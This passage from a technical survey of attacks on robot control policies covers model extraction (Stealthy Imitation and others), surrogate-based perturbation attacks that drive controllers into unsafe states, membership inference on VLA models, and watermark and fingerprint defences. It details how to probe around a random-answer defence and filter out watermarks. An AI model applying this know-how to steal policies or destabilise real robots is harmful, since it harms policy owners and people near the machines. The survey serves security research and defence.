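3. Run the victim, record its actions, and let the classifier identify its algorithm.
4. Train the copy with that algorithm, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and the copy earns reward for fooling it.
5. Repeat the training until a copy earns as much reward as the victim.

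On Cart-Pole, the classifier averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised PPO in 99% of cases but ACER in only 54%. It did better on Pong, where it identified every DQN policy.

Chen and colleagues tested the copying itself only on Cart-Pole. Copies trained with the right algorithm often earned the victim's full reward, while copies trained with the wrong one rarely did. For a PPO victim, the copy's action probabilities were close to the victim's in 97% of states. "Close" meant a Jensen-Shannon divergence (zero for identical probabilities) below 0.05. By the paper's formula, a victim that goes left with probability 0.8 and a copy that does so with probability 0.6 would just pass, at 0.048, so the 97% doesn't measure how often the two choose the same action.

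The attack saves a thief hardly any training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation step takes about as much work as training a new policy from scratch, and both require the environment and its reward. The attack is more useful to an attacker who wants a surrogate, because a policy trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the victim.

Chen's group demonstrated two uses of copying. In Pong, perturbations fooled the victim more often when the attacker computed them on a policy from the same algorithm family. The limit on perturbation size was 0.15, far larger than the 0.001 in the first Atari experiments. On Cart-Pole, copying also removed a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen policy. The group expects the method to work for robot navigation and motion control too, but tested it on neither.

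Continuous control could make copying easier in one respect. A Cart-Pole policy outputs only "left" or "right" at each step, whereas a Walker2d policy outputs six torques as real numbers. If the Walker2d policy were a linear function of its 17 inputs, an attacker could recover it with 18 well-chosen queries, using the same algebra that works on simple prediction services.

### What a control system withholds

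The attackers in both studies recorded the victim in its environment, so every observation they used was realistic. An attacker who can only send queries has to invent observations. This is easy for images, because every pixel has a known range. Zhuang (2025) points out in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* that a controller's inputs are a mixture of sensor readings whose meaning and scale the attacker may not know. Input 7 could be an angle in radians, a speed or a force.

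The effect of misjudging the scale of a controller's inputs compounds as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a controller has 17 inputs, and the attacker's guesses are centred correctly but spread ten times too widely. Each value then has a 16% chance of falling within two standard deviations of its true average. The chance that all 17 do is about one in 40 trillion, so practically every query describes a state that the robot never enters. The controller still produces outputs for these queries, but they may have little to do with how it controls the robot.

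### Searching for the victim's usual states

*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) presents an attack for this situation. The attacker can send the victim any list of numbers and receive an action whose components are each between −1 and 1. The attacker doesn't know what the inputs mean, their ranges, the reward, or how the victim was trained, and has no access to the environment.

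The attack models the victim's usual states as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a separate centre μ and spread σ for each input. It starts with μ = 0 and σ = 1 everywhere, then repeats these steps:

1. **Query.** Draw states s from the Gaussian, send them to the victim, and record its actions a*. Each round uses at least 100,000 queries, and more when the average spread is above 1.
2. **Clone.** Train the copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
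3. **Compare.** Let the copy choose its own actions â for states from the same Gaussian, and train a discriminator R̂(s, a) to tell the two sets of actions apart. It should output a number near 1 for the copy's actions and near 0 for the victim's.
4. **Reweight.** Give each state a weight that is large where the discriminator can recognise the victim's action, and compute a new centre and spread from the weighted states.

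The discriminator minimises

average of −log R̂(s, â) + average of −log(1 − R̂(s, a*))

The weight and the updates for each input are

r = −log R̂(s, a*)

μ′ = Σ r s / Σ r

σ′² = Σ r (s − μ′)² / Σ r

where the sums run over the queried states.

Suppose there is one input and the attacker has queried three states.

| State s | R̂ for the victim's action | Weight r |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
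| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

At states −1 and 0, the discriminator can't distinguish the copy's actions from the victim's. At state 1, it assigns an 80% probability to the action being the victim's, so the copy does not yet imitate the victim well there. The new centre is (1.61 − 0.69)/2.99 = 0.31, which moves the next round of queries towards state 1.

The attack moves in this direction because training shapes a policy in detail only in the states it visits. In those states, a slightly different lean may require a very different torque, so the copy needs many examples. Far from those states, training did not reward fine distinctions, and the output is often simple. It may stay at −1 or 1 whatever the input, which a copy learns quickly. Step 4 excludes states with such extreme actions.

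Zhuang and colleagues tested this idea with 600 Gaussians for each of three simulated bodies, with centres up to four standard deviations from the true centres. They trained a copy on 100,000 queries from each Gaussian and measured its error. The error tended to be larger when the Gaussian was closer to the victim's real states, with rank correlations of −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2d and −0.81 for HalfCheetah. This is strong evidence for these three policies, but all three used the same training algorithm and network design. A policy with complicated behaviour outside its usual states could mislead the search.

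The attacker uses the same relationship to identify which round produced the best guess. In every round, the attacker trains a new network on a fixed number of queries, and keeps the Gaussian on which that network makes the largest errors. The attacker then uses the remaining queries, at least a million, on states from that Gaussian and trains the final copy from scratch.

### How well the copies performed

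The table gives the return ratio, the copy's return divided by the victim's, averaged over five runs of the attack.

| Total queries | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 54.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| 5 million | 97.9% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| 10 million | 96.3% | 96.8% | 39.8% |
| 25 million | 91.5% | 98.3% | 66.0% |
| 50 million | 97.0% | 96.6% | 63.7% |

The attack reached over 97% on Hopper with 5 million queries. Random queries with a fixed spread of 10 reached 70% with the same number, so even poorly chosen queries provided some information. Their result fell below 25% when more queries were used. An attack adapted from image classifiers failed on all three bodies. It looks for individual inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree, and with an unlimited input range it can keep finding unrealistic ones.

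HalfCheetah was harder to copy than Hopper, probably because the first guess was much further off. Zhuang and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. A Gaussian with the right spread but a centre k standard deviations off has a divergence of k²/2. Hopper's divergence fell from 2.7 to 0.5, equivalent to a centre one standard deviation off. HalfCheetah's fell from 19.6 to 4.7, equivalent to about three standard deviations.

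A first guess of μ = 0 and σ = 1 suits a controller whose program rescales every reading before the point where the attacker's queries enter, but it would be a poor start for one that takes motor positions in thousands of encoder steps. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far off the first guess can be before the attack fails.

The copies also had the same network design as the victims. When the designs differed, the search for the usual states worked about as well, but the copies' returns varied more. Small errors accumulate in a closed loop, because a slightly wrong action leads to a state where the copy has fewer examples. If a copy has a 1% chance of a significant error at each step, it has a 99% chance of making at least one such error in 500 steps.

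The attack took less than two hours on one graphics card, while training the victim policies had taken between about 12 hours and two days.

### An arm in a simulator

Zhuang and colleagues also describe attacks on policies for the Franka Emika Panda robot arm, in a section titled "Real-world Robot Policy Stealing". The arm was simulated, but independent contributors had published the policies on Hugging Face.

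The usual starting guess was already close to the truth in these tasks, so the researchers moved every centre three standard deviations from its true value to test the search. They kept the true spread of each input, which a real attacker would not know. The tests therefore show whether the attack can correct a wrong centre, but not whether it can find the scale of unknown inputs.

| Task | 10 million queries | 50 million queries |
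|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 70% | 41% |
| Slide an object to a target | 3% | 21% |

Returns in these tasks run from −50 to 0, so the researchers added 50 to each policy's return before dividing the copy's by the victim's. In the sliding task, the victim averaged −12 and the ratio was 21%, so the copy averaged about −42, close to the worst possible score.

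In the sliding task, a copy can match most of the victim's actions and still fail. The arm acts mainly at the start, then waits while the object slides. Most of the training examples therefore show the arm waiting, and a copy can imitate those well without learning the push. In the pick-and-place task, more queries alone did not help. However, at 50 million queries, saving 3 million of them for the final copy instead of 1 million raised the ratio from 41% to 80%.

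### What 5 million queries would require

A robot that makes fifty decisions a second would need about 28 hours to answer 5 million queries. The 10 million that worked for Walker2d would take 56 hours, and 50 million would take more than eleven days.

However, an attacker could not make most of these queries on a physical robot. The attack draws each value in a query independently, so a query may combine a pose with joint speeds that no real movement produces. Even when the combination is possible, someone would have to put the robot in exactly that pose, moving at those speeds, for each query. The attack therefore needs an interface that accepts invented observations and returns actions. The robot's control rate would not limit the speed of queries through such an interface. At 10,000 answers a second, 5 million queries would take about eight minutes.

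A business customer is a more plausible attacker than an intruder with root access, who might be able to create such an interface but might also be able to copy the weights directly. According to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), companies increasingly offer robot policies as hosted services or as sealed packages that a partner runs on site. The partner can query the policy but can't see its weights. These policies take camera images and instructions, so the attacker knows the format and range of most inputs and has less need for Stealthy Imitation. To test a watermark, Liu and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train copies of π0.5 and another model, LingBot-VA. They weren't trying to find out how few queries a thief would need.

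The owner of a hosted policy can limit queries or charge for them. At a tenth of a cent each, 5 million queries would cost $5,000, which might still be less than the cost of developing a policy. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues that rate limits, fees and the copy's weaker performance could make copying unattractive, particularly for large policies trained on varied private data.

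An attacker who has a simulator of the robot and its task can take states from the simulator instead of inventing them. Developers already copy their own policies this way, usually to make them smaller or to merge several into one. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) copies a policy for robot air hockey. The copies first trained on 20,000 episodes (713,257 steps) played by the original. They then played another 20,000 episodes themselves, while the original supplied the action it would have taken at each step. This second stage corrects the copies in states that their own errors lead to. *Athena-WBC* (2026) uses the same approach to combine several humanoid controllers.

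The first stage of copying the air-hockey controller used about a seventh as many examples as the attack on Hopper. This is a rough comparison because the tasks differ, but it suggests that realistic states help an attacker a lot. Attackers can get such states from simulators, which are widely available for common robots. Stealthy Imitation is therefore most relevant to controllers whose machine and task the attacker can't identify or simulate, such as an unfamiliar industrial system on a network.

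There is little research on extracting robot policies. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from October 2025, calls such attacks limited and discusses the same three works by Behzadan, Chen and Zhuang. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), covers 96 papers on robots that use large pretrained models. The attacks it lists on the models themselves include ways to tell whether a recording was in the training data, but no extraction attack. Later work often builds a copy only as a step towards another goal. For example, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) copies a traffic-light controller using only the data from one approach road. Other attackers build a surrogate from recordings, without queries. No published study appears to have extracted a policy from a physical robot by querying it.

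### Answering impossible queries at random

Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the owner knowing the lowest and highest value of each input during training, which their attacker does not know. If any value in a query falls outside its range, the policy returns a random action. Refusing to answer would be worse, because it would tell the attacker that the query was out of range.

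The table shows the results after 50 million queries. The HalfCheetah figure without a defence is lower than the average in the earlier table because the attack's results vary widely between runs.

| | Return ratio without defence | Return ratio with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% |

The defence answers out-of-range queries with random actions, which steers the attacker's search in the wrong direction. The attack moves towards states where the victim is hard to imitate, and random actions are the hardest to imitate. With the defence, the attacker's Gaussian ended slightly further from the victim's real states than it started. Random answers are also common early in the attack. If each of a query's 17 values has a 90% chance of being in range, only 17% of queries receive a genuine answer.

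An attacker who knew about this defence could detect it by sending every query twice, because the undefended policy always gives the same answer to the same query, while a random answer changes. The attacker could also use this test to find the limits, by starting from a state with a repeatable answer, varying one input, and narrowing down its limit by repeated halving. Ten halvings, with two queries each, locate a limit to within a thousandth of the interval searched, so finding both limits for 17 inputs would take 680 queries. The attacker could then run Stealthy Imitation inside the range, where all answers are genuine.

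Zhuang and colleagues anticipate that attackers might look for randomness. They suggest replacing an out-of-range query with a fixed or random state inside the range and returning the answer for that state, but they did not test this. A fixed replacement would give repeatable answers, although the action would stop changing once an input crossed its limit, and an attacker could look for that too. A random replacement would still give different answers to repeated queries. An attacker could notice this unless the program also varied its genuine answers, which would make the robot's control somewhat worse.

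The defence also does nothing against an attacker who already knows the ranges. Manufacturers often publish joint limits and top speeds, and someone with an identical robot can record the rest. Queries based on these figures would receive correct answers.

Random actions could be dangerous for a robot in use. Zhuang and colleagues argue that the defence does not make the policy less useful, because it still answers valid queries correctly. But a hard shove or a faulty sensor can push a reading beyond anything seen in training, and a random action at that moment could make a stumbling robot fall. The owner should apply the defence only to outside queries, not to the robot's own sensor readings. If a customer's robot depends on a hosted policy, its genuine readings also arrive as outside queries, so the owner can't easily tell them from an attacker's.

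According to *Caliber* (2026), providers of other prediction services also can't reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use. The paper's defence therefore distorts answers to suspicious customers instead of banning them. This is riskier for a controller, because a distorted torque changes how a machine moves, while a slightly distorted confidence score is usually harmless.

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) protects published recordings of robot demonstrations by altering them so that models learn little from them. OpenVLA succeeded in 26% of simulated tasks after training on the altered recordings, compared with 73% after training on the originals. The method doesn't apply directly to a policy that answers queries, because the attacker supplies the policy's input images.

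A defence that leaves the attacker with a poor copy may also fail later. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences for language models looked effective immediately after copying but failed once the attacker trained the copy further. Nobody appears to have tested this on controllers. The HalfCheetah copies achieved only about two thirds of the victim's return, but an attacker with a simulator and a suitable reward could train one further.

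## Copying a controller by watching it, and attacking through the copy

Stealthy Imitation requires an attacker to send the victim queries it makes up and get answers back. An attacker who can't do this may still be able to record the robot at work, but will see only the states the robot's job takes it through.

### What a recording leaves out

To clone a policy, an attacker needs its observations and the actions that followed them. A bystander can estimate a wheeled robot's speed and turning rate from a video, and these are close to the commands a navigation policy gives. A walking policy's joint targets are much harder to recover from a video, because the low-level controller and the ground also shape the movement. *SoK* describes studies in which eavesdroppers recognised a robot's movements from its motor sounds, or from the size and timing of its encrypted messages. These signals reveal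 what the robot did but not what it observed, so the most likely sources of complete recordings are developers' published demonstrations and the robot's own logs.

Even complete recordings cover few states, because a good controller keeps the robot out of trouble. Suppose a robot's lean x grows by 10% per time step if nothing corrects it, and the victim's correction is 0.3x. The lean then shrinks by a fifth at every step:

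x′ = 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x

The recordings contain only leans of up to 1°. A copy learns the correction in that range with a constant error e. It has no examples of larger leans, so beyond 1° it keeps giving the correction for 1°.

Within the recorded range, the robot's lean under the copy follows x′ = 0.8x + e and settles at 5e. An error of 0.1° produces a harmless lean of 0.5°. With an error of 0.25°, the lean passes 1° at the eighth step. Beyond 1°, the copy's correction is too weak, and the lean grows until the robot falls. The robot can also fall under a copy that has no error in the recorded range. If someone pushes the robot to a lean of 4°, the victim reduces the lean to 3.2° and then 2.6°, while under the copy the lean grows to 4.1° and then 4.2°.

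So matching the recordings is a weak test of a copy. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* gives an extreme example, in which the owner of the recordings encoded the correct action in faint noise added to the images. SmolVLA, a small VLA model, learned to decode the action from the noise. Its average error was 0.015 on the altered images and 0.84 on ordinary ones, and it failed in all 500 simulated test runs. On a real two-armed robot, π0 succeeded in 90% and 60% of trials on two tasks after training on the original recordings, but failed every trial of both after training on altered ones.

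### Listing the networks that training could have produced

A controller copied only from recordings may be inaccurate in states the recordings don't contain. The attacker in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) also uses information about how the victim learned. This attacker knows the network's architecture and roughly knows the reward and the system's dynamics, but can't choose which states to observe.

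Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights θ until the expected return J(θ) stops improving, which happens where its gradient is close to zero. The attacker can estimate J for any weights by simulation, and so can search for all such points before observing the victim:

1. Lay a grid over the possible weights. At each grid point, estimate the gradient by increasing one weight at a time by a small amount c and dividing the change in J by c.
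2. Fit a smooth function to the estimates, to predict the gradient between grid points.
3. Use a constraint solver to find weights where the predicted gradient is zero, within a known margin of error. Each solution must be at least a distance b from the earlier ones. Stop when there are no more.
4. Observe the victim, and discard every candidate whose action ever differs from the victim's by more than a threshold ψ.

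Sajid and colleagues prove that at least one surviving candidate is within ψ of the victim in every state, including those the attacker never observed. The proof assumes that the margins of error are correct and that training ended where the gradient is zero.

They tested the attack on two simulated toy tasks. In one, a motor has to hold a pendulum upright. In the other, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

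| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action error ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before observing the victim | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Observations in each run | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, average of 25 runs | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Fewest and most candidates left | 1 and 13 | 2 and 23 |

In both tasks, 150 observations eliminated over 99% of the candidates. However, the copies in the mountain-car task could be very rough, because the permitted error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the control signal's normal range of −1 to 1. In one mountain-car run, three candidates matched all 150 observations, but one of them exceeded the permitted error in other states, and the attacker could not have known which. Sajid and colleagues measured only errors in the actions, so it is unknown whether the copies could climb the hill or serve as surrogates for an attack.

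The method depends on the network being tiny. The pendulum controller has 11 weights, so a grid with three values per weight has 3¹¹, or 177,147, points. A walking policy with 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 12 outputs has 81,420 weights. Even with only two values per weight, the number of points in its grid would have 24,510 digits.

A faster search would not be enough, because the list of candidates would also be enormous. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the policy's behaviour, and 256 units can be ordered in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways. An attacker could instead train a few hundred policies in a simulator and keep the one that best fits the recordings, but even with the victim's training algorithm, there is no guarantee that any of them would be close to the victim's policy.

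### An attack built from recordings of safe behaviour

An attacker can mislead a policy with perturbations computed on a surrogate, even if the surrogate doesn't reproduce the whole policy. Fan, Jiang and colleagues test this in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacking policies trained to earn reward while respecting a safety limit. The attacker never queries the victim, but has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, a simulator of the same task and the task's reward.

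The attacker first lets a learner practise the task in the simulator. A second network, ĉ, then learns to score states from the safe recordings as −1 and states the learner visited as +1. The learner trains further with a penalty for high-scoring states, and the attacker repeats the cycle once. The attacker then uses ĉ to estimate danger and the learner, π̂, as the surrogate. A third network, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

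The surrogate never trains to match the victim's actions, so it is really another policy for the same task. At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ))), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

The prediction starts from the true observation o, so the perturbation affects the prediction only by changing the action, unlike in attacks that lower the critic's value.

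In four of the five simulated tasks, a car or a drone had to either follow a circle without crossing a side boundary or travel down a corridor without leaving it or speeding. The fifth, in the driving simulator MetaDrive, had only a speed limit. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Task | Largest bound tested (ε) | No attack | Attack |
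|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| Car, corridor | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| Drone, circle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone, corridor | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| Car on a road (MetaDrive) | 0.007 | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The attack caused more unsafe steps than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and bound. The three exceptions were at the smaller bounds in the corridor tasks. On the road, the car's return fell by only 4%, so someone monitoring the return would probably have missed the speeding.

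Fan and colleagues also attacked a real robot, the ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled vehicle that drove around an indoor track. Its policy receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the robot's speed and turning rate, and outputs throttle and steering. With the change to each input limited to 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 steps. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random perturbations of the same size.

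The attacker did this by changing the policy's inputs in software, after the program had processed the camera image. Fan and colleagues assume an intruder who controls the perception software and can read and overwrite every observation. They did not try to deceive the camera, so their test, like the ANYmal test, injected an error in software on a real robot.

### How exact the surrogate has to be

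The robot tests also compared perturbations computed on the surrogate with those computed on the victim. The table shows the average share of a 300-step run in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. Without an attack, that share was 9%.

| Aim of the perturbation | Computed on the surrogate | Computed on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Make the next state look unsafe | 65.2% (17 of 19 runs left the track) | 81.9% (5 of 5) |
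| Change the action as much as possible | 34.7% (4 of 10) | 83.9% (5 of 5) |

Aiming for an unsafe state and aiming for the largest change in action worked equally well when the attacker had the victim's weights, but aiming for an unsafe state worked much better without them. One likely explanation is that the largest change in action depends on quirks that the surrogate and the victim may not share. Leaving the track takes a particular action, such as a sharp turn, and two competent driving policies probably turn in response to similar cues. An attacker who aims for an unsafe state can therefore use a less faithful surrogate.

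Using a surrogate also makes attacks lose more effectiveness on some tasks than on others. The next table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode in simulation for attacks that aim to cause an unsafe state, with ε = 0.10.

| Task | Random perturbation | Computed on the surrogate | Computed on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car, corridor | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
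| Drone, circle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone, corridor | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Attacking through the surrogate worked almost as well as using the victim's own weights for the car on the circle, but worse than random noise for the drone in the corridor. The surrogate attack on the drone did cause 256 unsafe steps once the perturbation bound rose to 0.20, so a larger perturbation can evidently make up for a poor surrogate.

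Two further tests suggest that the attack exploits the task more than the individual policy. In the first, the attacker learned from recordings of a different policy for the same task. Across 33 comparisons, the attack caused a median of 1.03 times as many unsafe steps as it did with the victim's own recordings. In the second, the researchers corrupted the recordings with noise or random behaviour, which raised the errors of the surrogate and the prediction model up to 100-fold. The attack kept between 71% and 125% of its effect on the car's circle task, but usually lost between 30% and 85% on the drone's circle task.

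These results together mean that there is no single level of accuracy at which a copy becomes dangerous. An attack can work without a high return ratio, since the surrogate here was never a copy. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work, because two policies can earn the same return and react differently to a perturbation. The only way for an attacker to find out how well a surrogate works is to test it on the victim or something very similar.

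Keeping the policy secret is therefore a weak defence, and corrupting the published recordings is unreliable. In the drone's corridor task, corrupted recordings sometimes made the attack up to 25 times as effective. Policy regularisation worked better. The best version cut unsafe steps from 96.8 to 0.8 for the car on the circle and from 65.6 to zero for the drone in the corridor. But regularisation also lowered normal performance, in one case reducing the return from 1,137 to 553.

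A wider safety margin helped with less loss of performance. Some policies for the car in the corridor drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less return, but they had no unsafe steps at bounds of up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their weights.

### Has anyone copied a large robot model?

The controllers copied so far have been small networks trained for one task. A VLA model has billions of weights and follows many instructions, so recordings of one robot at work would cover only a small part of what the model can do. An attacker might still be able to copy a single skill from those recordings.

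Developers already have methods for copying a controller by watching it. *TAD* (2026) describes a method that trains a VLA model using only another model's recorded behaviour, not its weights or action probabilities. The student, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, already completed the simulated pick-and-place task in 26.2% of attempts before this training. In each round, it makes 256 attempts, and a discriminator compares its behaviour with the teacher's. An earlier method, RPD, trains a student by reinforcement learning. It queries the VLA teacher at every step, according to *SynthDemo-RL* (2026). Liu and colleagues also trained copies of π0.5 and LingBot-VA on the teachers' outputs to test their watermark.

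In all three cases, the researchers chose a teacher they were free to run. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have extracted a VLA policy that its owner was trying to protect. *SoK* lists no such attack. A later survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, sorts 58 attacks into twelve categories by where the attacker first interferes, and none is for copying a model.

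The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that VLA policies are safe from copying. The training methods exist, and a customer who can run a hosted policy has everything needed to use them, except a simulator for the methods that require practice. It is still unknown how many recordings or queries a thief would need, and how many of the original's skills the copy would have.

### Recognising a model's training data

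Researchers have shown that VLA models leak a narrower kind of information, namely whether a given recording was in their training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has the recording tries to find this out. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, split the demonstrations for each of the four LIBERO task groups in half. They trained OpenVLA and π0-fast, a variant of π0 that outputs discrete action tokens, on one half and kept the other for comparison.

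The simplest attack with black-box access gives the model the image and instruction from a recorded step, then compares the model's action with the recorded one. A close match suggests the model was trained on that step. Peng and colleagues measured success as the probability that a step from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The averages were 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the steps outside the training data, the attack identified 70% of OpenVLA's training steps.

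Averaging over a whole demonstration made the attack almost perfect on OpenVLA. The attacker did not need the recorded actions, because OpenVLA moved more smoothly through demonstrations it had trained on, and smoothness alone gave a score of 0.999. The smoothness attack averaged only 0.61 on π0-fast, so it doesn't work on every VLA model.

The leak grew as the model learned its task. For OpenVLA on one task group, the single-step score was 0.50 before the additional training, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but made the robot fail far more often. Randomly switching off parts of the network while it ran was the best compromise. It lowered the score to 0.72 and left a success rate of 67%, compared with around 70% without the defence.

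A successful attack shows whether a recording the attacker already has was used to train the policy. It could reveal that a company trained its robots on recordings from a particular home or hospital, or help a dataset's owner prove unauthorised use. It does not reveal the policy's weights or its actions in new situations. At most, it might help a thief choose training data for a copy by showing which public recordings the original policy was trained on.

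These figures probably overstate the risk for data used in the first, general stage of a VLA model's training, which Peng and colleagues did not test. In that stage, a model usually trains on far more recordings and repeats each one less often. OpenVLA's additional training for one task group used 3.2 million examples drawn from only 216 demonstrations, so the model processed the same steps many times.

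## Detecting a copied robot policy

An owner may need to prove that a competitor's robot runs a copy of their policy when it behaves suspiciously like their own robot. Membership inference can link a policy to a recording in its training data, but it doesn't show that the policy was copied from another one. The owner can't compare the two networks because the competitor keeps the weights hidden. A contract or a court might give the owner access to the commands that reach the motors, but otherwise the only evidence may be a video of the robot moving.

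Similar behaviour is weak evidence that a robot policy was copied. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that different policies can succeed at a task in almost the same way. The owner needs a test that separates copies from independently trained policies. A watermark is a signal that the owner plants in the policy for this purpose. A fingerprint is a test of peculiarities the policy already has, so it doesn't require changing the policy.

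A thief may run the stolen policy itself or train a new policy on its outputs. A mark that identifies the original may not carry over to the new policy, as Chen and colleagues found on Cart-Pole.

### A fingerprint for game agents

*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses universal perturbations as fingerprints for Atari policies. An owner needs a perturbation that works only on the original policy and its copies, not one that works on many policies, as an attacker would like. FLARE therefore searches for perturbations that change the original policy's actions but have little effect on five independently trained policies.

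To check a suspect policy, the verifier adds each of ten such perturbations to the suspect's observations for 40 steps of a game. If the suspect and the victim choose the same action in at least half of those steps, the perturbation counts as a vote for theft. The verifier concludes that the suspect is a stolen copy if a majority of the ten votes are for theft.

In tests on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, FLARE identified every unmodified copy and flagged no independent policy as a copy. The lack of false positives is less convincing for policies trained with the victim's own algorithm, because Tekgul and Asokan had used those same policies to design the perturbations. After further training on the game, the Pong copies were still recognisable, with nine or ten votes each. Two of the three Ms. Pac-Man copies escaped detection, but they also played much worse. A stolen Pong policy that was adversarially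 trained to resist perturbations received no votes and played as well as before. The owner can counter this by training the original in the same way before computing its fingerprints.

FLARE would be awkward to use on a walking robot, because the verifier must make the policy act wrongly for 40 steps. At 50 decisions a second, that takes 0.8 seconds, which could be long enough to cause a fall. Tekgul and Asokan tested only policies that choose from a short list of actions. They also tried to extract policies with Chen's method, but the copies played too badly to be useful, so they did not test FLARE on retrained policies.

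### A signal in the robot's movements

Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), a watermark that *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* introduced in December 2025, requires only a recording made from outside the robot. It relies on the randomness of continuous-control policies, which typically draw each action from a bell curve:

a = μ(o) + Σ(o) ε

Here μ(o) and Σ(o) are the curve's centre and spread, and ε is fresh random noise at every step. CoNoCo replaces ε with a sequence W that it generates from a secret number. A filter confines W to a secret band of frequencies, and rescaling gives it the same average size as ε. Each action keeps the same probabilities, and only the relation between successive actions changes, because W follows a pattern that the owner can regenerate.

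The owner can't compare W with the recorded movement step by step, because the motors and body delay and smooth every command. CoNoCo instead compares them one frequency at a time, using a quantity called coherency:

C(f) = |S_WG(f)| / √(S_WW(f) × S_GG(f))

G is the robot's measured speed. S_WW and S_GG are the power of the two signals at frequency f, and S_WG measures how consistently they vary together. C lies between 0 and 1, like the size of a correlation. If the body responds linearly and in the same way throughout, it changes the strength and timing of each frequency, but these changes cancel out in C, so the owner doesn't need a model of the robot.

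The detection score is C averaged over the secret band and all measured directions or joints. The owner may not know how many decisions the robot makes per second, so the program tries many rates and keeps the highest score. The program also estimates how long the robot had been running when the recording began.

The robot's ordinary movement lowers the score C. If the watermark supplies a tenth of the power in the band, C is √0.1, or about 0.32. Two unrelated signals would score about 0.1 by chance with 5,000 measurements analysed in blocks of 64, so the watermark would still stand out. A longer recording lowers the chance score.

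The real-world test used a RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, which drove to random goals while a motion-capture system tracked it. The researchers made 40 recordings with the watermark and 40 without, each 50 seconds long. In simulation, they used video of a navigating vehicle, a pendulum and HalfCheetah, with 100 runs for each. The paper reports near-perfect detection in simulation and strong detection on the real robot. Testing with the wrong secret number did not reveal the watermark, and the policies earned about the same reward with the watermark as without it. The first choice of band made the pendulum perform worse, so the pendulum needed some adjustment.

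These tests did not include ordinary camera footage of a real robot, and the simulated camera always had a clear view. CoNoCo also works by replacing the random noise in a policy's actions, so it can't be used on a robot that always takes the mean action.

A thief who works out the secret band could filter it out of the commands. The paper argues that this would damage the robot's behaviour, and demonstrates it with an artificial signal that has 60% of its content in the band. But the watermark is easier to detect in a band that the robot hardly uses, so the owner has a reason to choose one, and filtering out such a band does little harm.

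Liu and colleagues tested this kind of filter on a simpler mark, made of sine waves between 1 and 2 hertz, in the commands of two large robot models. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the filter reduced single-run detection from 82% to 17% on π0.5 and from 95% to 18% on LingBot-VA, while changing the commands only slightly. Liu and colleagues did not test the filter on CoNoCo, but CoNoCo also concentrates its signal in one band.

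### A secret starting point for VLA models

The watermark that Liu and colleagues proposed in June 2026 is harder to filter out. It works on VLA models that refine random numbers into an action chunk, such as π0.5, and on world action models such as LingBot-VA. The owner mixes the ordinary starting noise z with a reference r generated from a secret key:

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

If z and r are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, then z′ has the same distribution. The tests used β = 1 in up to five chunks per run, which completely replaces the ordinary noise in those chunks. The model then turns z′ into movements, which spreads the mark over many frequencies.

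To check a suspect, the owner records its motor commands y and searches for the starting noise that would have produced them:

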